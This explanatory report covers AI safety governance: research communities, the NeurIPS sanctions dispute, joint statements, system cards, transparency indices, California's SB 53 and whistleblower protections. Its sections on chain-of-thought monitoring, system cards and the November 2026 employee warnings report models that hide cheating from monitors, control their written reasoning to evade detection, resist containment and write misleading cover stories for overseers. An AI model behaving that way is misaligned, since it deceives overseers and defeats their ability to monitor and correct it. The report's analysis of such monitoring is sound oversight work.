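Co-authorship also cannot show what the two camps study. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort the abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences over the same six years. Safety had overtaken ethics by 2025, and 97.1% of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at general AI and language-processing conferences, compared with about two thirds of ethics papers. Research on race was much more concentrated. Of the 254 papers focused on race, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that publish only 2.5% of all the papers, and only 30 appeared at the four machine learning conferences where most safety research is published.

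Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro had instructed the classifier to put papers on social bias in language models under ethics unless they treated it mainly as a frontier safety problem, and they concede that this makes the separation of race from safety "partly true by construction". They offer three checks meant to be independent of this choice, but one of them, how often safety papers mention race, plainly depends on it. The other two are more convincing because they concern where the papers on race appeared and how they were worded. Only 3 of the 254 abstracts described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

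The split between safety and ethics research causes practical problems. Several papers found that toxicity filters, or training intended to make models behave better, harmed speakers of African American English. These are faults in safety methods, but the papers present them as ethics research, so someone searching for safety papers may never find them.

### Real disagreement or separate institutions

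Some of the division is about priorities. Critics of safety research argue that warnings about extinction draw money and attention away from harms that people already suffer, especially people in marginalised groups. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Rolling Stone that a takeover by smarter machines was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Contact between the two sides will not remove this disagreement, because they rank the dangers differently.

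Safety and ethics researchers also want different kinds of evidence. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers and 69% of ethics papers used automated metrics, while 1% of safety papers and 10% of ethics papers drew on data from participants. Engineers complain that they can seldom work out from a demand for "justice" what to change in a model.

Silva and Oduro look beyond method for their own explanation. Following the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, they argue that safety researchers take a Western, white and wealthy idea of the human to stand for everyone, and they trace the movement's intellectual roots to eugenics. The history of an idea doesn't determine whether the danger it describes is real. But their question of whose harm counts as a catastrophe can be answered in practice by looking at the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish. These set thresholds for help with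 weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have none for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it.

Roytburg and Miller think the barriers between AI ethics and AI safety are more social and institutional than intellectual. The two fields have separate funders, university departments and specialist conferences, and they often work on the same problem under different names. Ethics researchers who want transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability are both trying to find out why a model did something. Accountability in ethics overlaps with what safety researchers call scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise systems too complex to check directly.

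Overlapping topics do not prove that people would agree if they met. Silva and Oduro's figures also fit poorly with part of this explanation, because most safety and ethics papers already appear at the same large conferences, yet their authors still tend to write with others in their own camp. Publishing at a conference with 5,000 papers may not bring researchers into contact, and separate funding could matter more, but neither study measured that.

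Roytburg and Miller's suggested remedies include shared tests and joint conference tracks judged by mixed panels. One shared test would require a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating groups fairly. Researchers could use it without first agreeing on which danger is worse. A filter that blocked African American English along with abuse would fail, and both camps would understand why.

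### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute, March 2026

Researchers from the United States and China have also been collaborating less. According to The Wire China, Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney studied 1.4 million publications and found that joint AI research between the two countries peaked in 2019. NeurIPS was still one of the main places where researchers from both countries met, and in 2025 China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented there.

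On 23 March 2026 the American foundation that runs NeurIPS published the handbook for its December conference, stating that it would not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing organisations under US sanctions. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions. The handbook linked to a search tool run by OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers the sanctions. Anyone who looked up Huawei, SenseTime or Megvii there would have concluded that NeurIPS had barred their researchers.

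The tool covers several lists with very different effects. Americans may do almost no business with Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), the people and organisations on the strictest list. Caixin's summary placed Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii among the SDNs, but they are on a separate list that restricts Americans from investing in them. By linking to the whole tool, NeurIPS had also barred companies on the investment list from publishing.

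The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main society for computer scientists, responded on 25 March. It called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting to NeurIPS and reviewing for it, according to Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026). It also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues if NeurIPS did not correct the rule. The threat was serious because many Chinese universities use that list to judge their staff.

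On 26 March the China Association for Science and Technology, an umbrella body for the country's scientific societies, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026). By then two Tencent researchers had declined senior roles at the conference. Outside China, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no link to a listed institution, also protested, refusing to review that year, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

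On 27 March, CAST stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS and offered to fund other conferences instead. It would no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers as evidence of achievement in applications to its own programmes, but it would recognise the same work if a Chinese scholarly society had assessed it.

NeurIPS apologised the same day. In a notice kept on its conference website, *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), it blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers and said it had never intended "to restrict participation beyond our mandatory compliance obligations". The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only SDNs and anyone NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". Institutions on the other lists may submit. The new text wrongly places OFAC under the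 State Department. It also doesn't define "affiliated", so a professor with an unpaid post at a sanctioned institute could not tell whether they may submit.

Lawyers and publishers had argued over sanctions rules before. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, which allowed IEEE's journals to keep reviewing work from Iran and Cuba. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, wanted NeurIPS to tell researchers whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption. That is a fair request, because people are more easily persuaded that the law requires a restriction when they can see that someone tested the law's limits.

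The apology did not end the boycott. CAST kept its position into April. One Chinese researcher who had helped run reviewing at earlier conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit because they feared that submitting would look politically incorrect and damage their careers. The China Computer Federation had threatened to act only if NeurIPS refused to change the rule, which gave it an easy way to back down, but CAST had attached no such condition to its measures.

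The effect on participation is hard to measure. NeurIPS (2025) counted 21,575 submissions and 21,921 technical reviewers the previous year. In August NeurIPS (2026) reported 477 workshop proposals, "a significant increase" on 2025. It invited 1,021 people to review those proposals and recruited 353, but without a figure for earlier years it is impossible to tell whether the dispute lowered uptake. None of these numbers is broken down by country, so growth elsewhere could hide a boycott. If Chinese authors had written 40% of the papers in 2025 and a fifth of them stayed away in 2026, growth of about 13% everywhere else would have kept the total the same.

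Attendance figures were not yet available in early December, because the conference was due to open on 6 December in Sydney, with smaller sites in Paris and Atlanta. Its programme suggests that Chinese institutions had not fully withdrawn. Tie-Yan Liu of the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing was to give the first talk in Sydney. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) described Liu as the first person working at a mainland Chinese university or institute to give an individual invited talk at the main site. A tutorial chair came from Peking University.

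A low Chinese turnout in Sydney would not prove that the March boycott had worked, because researchers who submit papers may still be unable to attend. The CCF had downgraded IJCAI, another large AI conference, but according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, Chinese researchers did not submit fewer papers and sent more than anyone else. Visa problems then kept many of them from attending.

NeurIPS could have caught its mistake within minutes by checking its rule on who may take part against the institutions of the previous year's authors, which included Huawei. Before publishing such a rule, organisers can run this check and ask a few of those the rule would exclude to read it.

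### How scientists write joint documents

When scientists from different countries want to show governments that they agree, they often write a document together. Three international projects have done this in quite different ways.

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. About 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominate people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide on the text. They assess the evidence and do not recommend policies.

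The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a meeting that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, including staff of leading American and Chinese institutions. A committee of scientists and officials prepared a draft, collected comments and published what had broad support. The document lists research problems under three headings: assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and controlling them once they are in use.

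The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are smaller private meetings between senior scientists, mostly from China and the West. They began in October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio, Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed a list of "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction.

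| | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus | IDAIS statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Independent experts under one chair | A committee, with comments from participants | A small invited group |
| Drafting | Repeated outside review; the writers decide | Draft, comments, then points of broad support | Negotiated at a meeting |
| Dissent | Writers describe it in the text | Contested points tend to drop out | People who disagree need not sign |
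| Governments | Commission it and nominate advisers | One government hosts and helps to organise | Not parties |
| What readers get | A survey of the evidence | A list of research problems | Specific demands |

These methods produce different kinds of agreement. A list of research priorities is the easiest to accept because nobody has to give anything up. A company can endorse every item in the Singapore Consensus without changing what it funds. The signatories of the Beijing statement took a clearer position, but they had chosen to attend, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other scientists think. The *International AI Safety Report* is the most useful of the three for learning what experts still dispute.

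Government involvement gives a document weight but also exposes it to politics. The United States backed the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and, as TIME reported, declined to back the second, although the method had hardly changed.

The split between safety and ethics also affects policy through the choice of who writes a report and what it covers. Roytburg and Miller complain that international safety reports largely neglect bias and fairness. Their criticism is too harsh on the 2025 edition, which had a section on bias, but it fits the 2026 edition better, because the writers narrowed it to emerging risks and gave bias no section of its own. When a topic is missing, readers may assume the writers agreed that it matters less, even if they only decided to leave it to others.

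### Rival companies on readable reasoning, July 2025

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second model can read it and sometimes catch a plan to cheat before the model acts. In a study OpenAI published in March 2025, a monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of certain cheats on programming tasks, while one that saw only the model's actions caught 60%. When OpenAI's researchers penalised the model for thinking about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it in its reasoning.

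That experiment worried researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere. On 15 July 2025, 41 of them published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, arguing that developers could easily lose this way of watching their models. Its lead authors were Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni of the testing organisation Apollo Research. The others included Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Hinton and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever endorsed it separately.

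They asked frontier developers to do three things:

- develop standard tests of how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning
- publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models
- take the results into account when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

They also admitted that a model's written reasoning can be incomplete. That spring, Anthropic had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one. Reading the reasoning will therefore catch some bad plans, but a model may still have one even if its chain of thought looks innocent.

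Developers have done the most work on measurement. In October 2025, Google DeepMind researchers proposed scoring whether a person can follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. OpenAI published a set of 13 tests that December. Several of the people involved had signed the joint paper, so that paper was partly a plan for their own work. But each company built its own tests, and scores from the two sets cannot be compared.

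OpenAI used readable reasoning in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5. It reported signs of deception in 2.1% of that model's reasoning answers, down from 4.8% for an earlier model, o3. These figures show how often a monitor flagged something, but not how much it missed.

A company can break a norm without meaning to. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the scoring system in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. The same error had affected two earlier models. A model scored in this way can learn to write reasoning that looks good, as the signatories had warned. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the error, but an automatic check on what the scoring system could see might have prevented it.

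The last request was the hardest to meet because it sometimes requires a developer to give up a faster or more capable model whose reasoning is harder to read. Publishing test scores does not show that any developer has done this. The signatories also wrote as individuals, so although well-informed people at competing companies agreed about a danger, none of those companies had promised anything.

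### Whether agreement on paper changes conduct

An agreement can be credited with changing behaviour only if its signatories then started doing something burdensome that they probably would not have done otherwise. Few joint statements meet this standard, often because the practice came first. The thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks in companies' safety frameworks resemble the red lines signed in Beijing in March 2024, but Anthropic had published its first framework six months earlier. OpenAI was also warning developers against penalising models for bad thoughts four months before the joint paper. Both documents were still useful, because they spread an existing practice or made it harder to abandon.

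Research output is a fairer test of the Singapore Consensus's influence, although joint testing by government institutes could also show an effect. Silva and Oduro counted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, of which only 28 were mainly about dangerous-capability tests, scheming and deception, biological risk, or control of models that may be trying to do harm. The Consensus called for work on several of these problems. It appeared in May 2025, too late to affect most of those papers, but somebody could repeat the count for 2027. Any rise would have to be compared with the trend in topics that the Consensus left out, because safety research as a whole is growing quickly.

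Vague wording makes all such tests harder. One of the Beijing red lines is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This sounded strict in 2024, but by 2026 AI was doing much of the work of building its successors, which made it less clear what the wording prohibited. If a manager approves a three-month project in which AI agents design and run thousands of experiments, the company can say that a human approved it. A critic can answer that nobody approved the individual improvements, and both could still endorse the red line as written. The joint paper on readable reasoning has the same weakness in its recommendation that developers "consider" how their decisions affect monitoring, because a company can consider the effect and then ignore it.

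Drafters sometimes choose vague words deliberately. Chinese and American scientists might have signed nothing if they had first had to define "approval", and a vague text keeps them talking. It causes problems when readers mistake the text for a settled rule.

A simple exercise can reveal the difference before anyone signs. Suppose four companies accept the sentence "Developers should obtain adequate outside testing before releasing a powerful model." The organiser asks each of them privately whether five invented releases would comply:

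1. An outside team tested the model for two months and published everything.
2. Nobody outside the company saw the model.
3. Outsiders had two days.
4. Outsiders had two months, but the company could veto their report.
5. Outsiders tested an earlier version, and the company then trained the model further.

All four companies will probably accept the first release and reject the second. If they disagree about the other three, they have agreed that testing should happen, but not on how long it should last, who controls the report or which version counts. The organiser can then ask them to put a number of days in the text, or print the disagreement beside the sentence, so that a minister reading it does not assume the companies have promised more than they have.

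## Company disclosure and protection for staff who raise concerns

People have reason to rely on an AI company's promise only if they can find out whether the company kept it. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) compare AI with air travel. Passengers trust an aircraft maker because technology, laws and institutions keep aeroplanes safe, not because of the maker's publicity. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI developers should make verifiable claims, meaning statements that are precise enough to be false and whose truth people can judge from evidence and arguments.

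Many promises by AI developers can't be checked. One of the examples Brundage and colleagues give is a promise to "assess and report any harmful societal impacts" of a developer's systems. It has no deadline, and the developer decides what counts as an impact, so nobody could show that the developer had broken it.

### Turning a promise into a checkable claim

Brundage and colleagues borrow a method from the nuclear, aviation and defence industries, where engineers separately set out their claims, the evidence, and the arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. A developer could use the method to replace a vague promise with a specific one, such as this invented example: "In each quarter, fewer than 0.5% of conversations with our chatbot will contain usable help with fraud. We will publish the figure within 30 days of the quarter's end."

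To check it, an outsider would need:

- a written definition of "usable help with fraud", with examples on both sides of the line
- the number of conversations examined and the rule for choosing them
- the versions of the chatbot in use that quarter
- the error rates of the software that sorted the conversations, measured against human judgment
- confirmation from someone outside the company who has seen the raw conversations, since users' privacy rules out publishing them.

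The software's error rates can determine whether the company has kept its promise. Suppose the software flags 45 of 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, or 0.45%, and the company announces success. If the software misses half the real cases and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is 0.9% and the company has broken its promise. If it catches every real case but also flags 0.4% of harmless conversations, about 40 of the 45 are false alarms and the chatbot is much safer than the company thinks.

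Some important claims cannot be tested this way. For example, whether a company has kept a promise not to build systems "intended to cause harm" depends on what its managers intended. Brundage and colleagues also accept that checking claims is not enough to make developers behave well, and that governments and standards bodies have to give them reasons to do so. Companies will usually make vague promises unless they expect to be rewarded for precise ones, which are easier to break.

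### Reading a system card

Most of these claims appear in the system cards that accompany new models. A card should state which version of the model was tested, by whom, under what conditions and with what results, and what the developer left out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is more than 200 pages long and is a good one to practise on. Anthropic released *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November, but readers can look for the same information in any card.

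Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for everyone, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Tests of Mythos therefore measure what the model can do, and tests of Fable measure what the public can get from it. Anthropic also tested an earlier snapshot (a copy saved during training) without harmlessness safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens may look less knowledgeable than it is. That is sensible, but Anthropic reports it inconsistently. At the start of its summary of catastrophic risks, it says it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot, but two pages later it says several biology scores came from the earlier one.

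Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside organisations helped design some of the biology tests, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked whether the model could automate AI research. An outsider who designs a test has less influence than one who runs it and interprets the result. Anthropic made the final judgments about risk.

The conditions of a test can matter as much as the score. In one exercise that Anthropic describes, five teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an engineered disease with the help of an AI model. Teams with plant disease specialists did only slightly better than teams without. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but Anthropic describes no team that worked without it, so their opinion is the only evidence of how much it helped.

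Small differences between scores deserve little attention. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, far above the experts' average of 0.221. Anthropic had just updated the test's software. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 under the old version but lost by 0.55 to 0.59 under the new one. Anthropic reasonably treats such gaps as meaningless. Chemists' opinions of Mythos 5.1 varied much more. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0 out of 4.

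The most serious question about biology was whether the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, and no score settled it. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not, because its original ideas were weak and its strategic judgment was poor. Readers have to decide how far to trust that conclusion, and Anthropic's unflattering admissions give them some reason to trust it. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after incidents in its cybersecurity tests, and it reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent models.

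The card has only a brief, general description of the training data. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the previous versions' size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Withholding most of this protects Anthropic's business and has little to do with safety. The training data is an exception, because a model that saw the test questions during training may score well without having the ability the test should measure.

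Findings in different parts of a system card sometimes need to be read together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. It also reports that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. Flags may therefore have fallen because Astra misbehaved less or because monitoring missed more. If a monitor caught 80% of the old model's bad actions and only 40% of the new one's, flags would halve with no improvement in behaviour. Detection is unlikely to have fallen that far, since OpenAI saw Astra evade monitors mainly when it had told the model to try, but a reader who sees only the first result will be too confident that behaviour improved.

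Cards also change after publication. Within four weeks, OpenAI had listed six updates to the Astra card. It corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test, removed a chart to reduce confusion, and added that a lack of observed failures did not prove the model reliable in other settings. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview after one day, removing a quotation that came from a different model and correcting its account of what an outside group, Eleos AI Research, had found. Anyone citing a card should therefore give its date and read the outside group's own report if there is one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has its change log at the top, which makes the date easier to find.

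### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, compares how much companies disclose. It has 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals its largest sources of training data, the energy it used or its policy on whistleblowers. A company gets one point for each indicator on which its disclosure is specific enough, and it can contest its scores before they are published.

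| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (the BigCode project) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) |

The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), concludes that the progress of 2024 has reversed. The averages exaggerate both the progress and the reversal.

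In 2023 the researchers looked only for information that was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Readers learned more as a result, but much of the gain came because the researchers had asked. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, adding questions on how companies acquire data and monitor their models. They also had to gather the information on six companies themselves.

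The list of scored companies also changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by about 6 points, from 55 to 49, while the overall average fell by 17. Most of the overall drop came from replacing five companies that had averaged 63 with four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, that averaged 22. But some companies clearly became more secretive. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model.

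The researchers scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. No company disclosed enough about how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

The index measures how much a company discloses, so IBM's score of 95 and Anthropic's 46 don't show whose model is more dangerous. Each indicator counts equally, so disclosing how much water a company used in training counts as much as disclosing its tests for dangerous abilities. Only ten indicators cover a model's risks and the measures to reduce them, and a company could miss all ten and still score 90. The researchers also judge whether a disclosure is detailed enough, which is different from checking that it is true.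 The individual indicators are more useful than the total. A customer can look up, for example, whether a developer lets outsiders test its models before release.

### What the law requires

Wan and colleagues doubted that market forces would improve disclosure on many of these subjects. Three sets of rules now require some of it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
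|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | Providers of general-purpose models that sign it; the safety chapter covers only the most capable models |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Similar documents | A summary of training data, which the EU's AI Act requires anyway; most safety documents go to regulators |
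| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

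California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the new bill as a "very light-touch approach", but it gives companies' voluntary promises legal force. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). ZwillGen, another firm, warns that misleading statements may now lead to civil liability. This gives companies an incentive to promise less in their frameworks.

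Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. An official can therefore check later whether a company removed a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

California's law defines an incident narrowly. It covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control over the model, but only if someone is injured or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe more likely. If AI agents broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, the break-in might not count as an incident.

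Signing the EU's voluntary code is a convenient way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.002% of a year's revenue, while Europe's is 3%. But the public sees more under California's law, because companies give most of their safety documents to European regulators privately.

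There is still little evidence on compliance. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, published its framework in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) before the law took effect, and uses the same framework to meet the EU's code. California will publish its first anonymised summary of reported incidents in 2027 at the earliest, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether companies report what they should.

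### Late, vague and altered disclosures

Companies have often published safety information too late to be useful. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a six-page model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card in August. By then, customers had already built products on the models. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, saying that it was not a frontier model. SB 53 requires companies to publish a report no later than they release a new model, but they can still dispute which models the law covers.

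Undefined terms can cause disputes even when a company publishes everything on time. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project read the company's framework as requiring extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act alone for long periods. According to Fortune, OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous but maintained that it had complied. Whoever is right, OpenAI wrote the rule and then interpreted it after the release. A worked example in the framework showing when the safeguards applied might have prevented the dispute.

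AI companies sometimes change their safety promises without saying so. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, noticed that the company had dropped a commitment to test further-trained versions of its models. OpenAI had not included this in its list of changes. Anthropic weakened a more important promise in February 2026, when it gave up its commitment to stop training more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards. But it announced and defended the change, so critics could respond.

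A long document is also a poor way to tell people about something that affects them. Anthropic's first system card for Claude Fable 5, published on 9 June 2026, included a safeguard that made the model less effective at helping people build frontier models. Unlike the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, it would "not be visible to the user", according to a passage that a reader copied into Hacker News' *System Card* discussion. A researcher getting bad answers would not have known why. Two days later, Anthropic changed the description in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. It explained in the change log that the model would now pass such requests to a weaker Opus model, and noted where readers could find the old version. The quick reversal supports disclosure, because people can only object to a safeguard they know about.

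SB 53 requires developers to publish and explain any material change to their framework within 30 days, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). A company could therefore loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change almost a month later. A company's own list of changes may be incomplete, so it is safer for readers who depend on a framework to save a dated copy and compare it with each new version.

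### Staff as a source of information

System cards mostly describe models that a company has decided to release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular assessments of the risk from models they use internally, but these assessments are not public. Employees are often the only people outside management who know what an unreleased model did in testing, or whether the company skipped a test.

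For years, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged former employees from speaking openly about the company. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

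OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual. That summer a co-founder of Anthropic acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also restricted criticism, and said it would not enforce those terms.

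Keeping the agreements secret did more damage than their ban on criticizing the company. If former employees say nothing bad about a company, outsiders may take their silence as a good sign. Outsiders could have discounted that silence if they had known about the agreements, but former employees were also barred from revealing that the agreements existed.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the dangers of AI were not yet illegal. They asked companies to:

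- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop punishing critics financially
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and already had an anonymous hotline. The last request, for some right to go public, was the most contentious. An employee may misjudge a danger outside their own field, and a company cannot take back a leaked secret. But without such a right, a company can ignore internal complaints without consequences. The letter made publication a last resort, which works only if internal complaints get a response within a reasonable time.

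The law has since met some of these requests. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. These employees may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, and the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers nationwide.

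SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If a company promises in its framework to test every model for help with cyberattacks, then skips the test to meet a launch date, SB 53 protects a member of the testing team who reports this to the Attorney General. A salesperson who reported the same thing would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. That law probably applies here, because SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. If either employee went to a journalist instead, neither law would clearly protect them.

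### The warnings of November 2026

Many employees have gone to journalists anyway. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for human monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and staff who knew the models feared executives would put profits first.

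OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither company disputed that the models were hard to control. Anthropic's reply is also an argument against one solution under discussion, reserving the best models for the companies' own use. Outsiders would learn even less under that plan, because a company that never releases a model has little reason to publish a system card for it.

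The report is important evidence, but it has limits. Two dozen people are a small share of the two companies' staff, and the most worried employees are the most likely to talk to a reporter. Those who spoke gave no test scores that an outsider could check. Their account is broadly consistent with what the companies had published about weaker models. In September OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour. Many employees also own shares that would lose value if their warnings led to delays, so they are less likely to have exaggerated for personal gain.

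Either company could make the dispute easier to settle without revealing how its models work. It could publish how many containment tests its strongest internal model has taken, how many the model has failed, and what result would make the company stop using it. An employee who thinks a figure is wrong could then tell the Attorney General which one to check.

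## Letting outsiders and rivals test models

When an employee warns the authorities that a company's test results are wrong, somebody still has to check the results. In third-party evaluation, people who do not work for a model's developer test the model. These evaluators may come from a specialist organisation such as METR or Apollo Research, a government institute, a university or a rival company. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want to make such checks mandatory, though lawmakers are still learning how the checks can go wrong.

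### The steps of an external test

Most of what can go wrong depends on decisions made before testing begins, so the developer and the evaluator should agree on these points in writing first.

1. **Evaluator.** Choose people who know the danger in question and gain nothing from a particular result. Publish who chose them and who paid.
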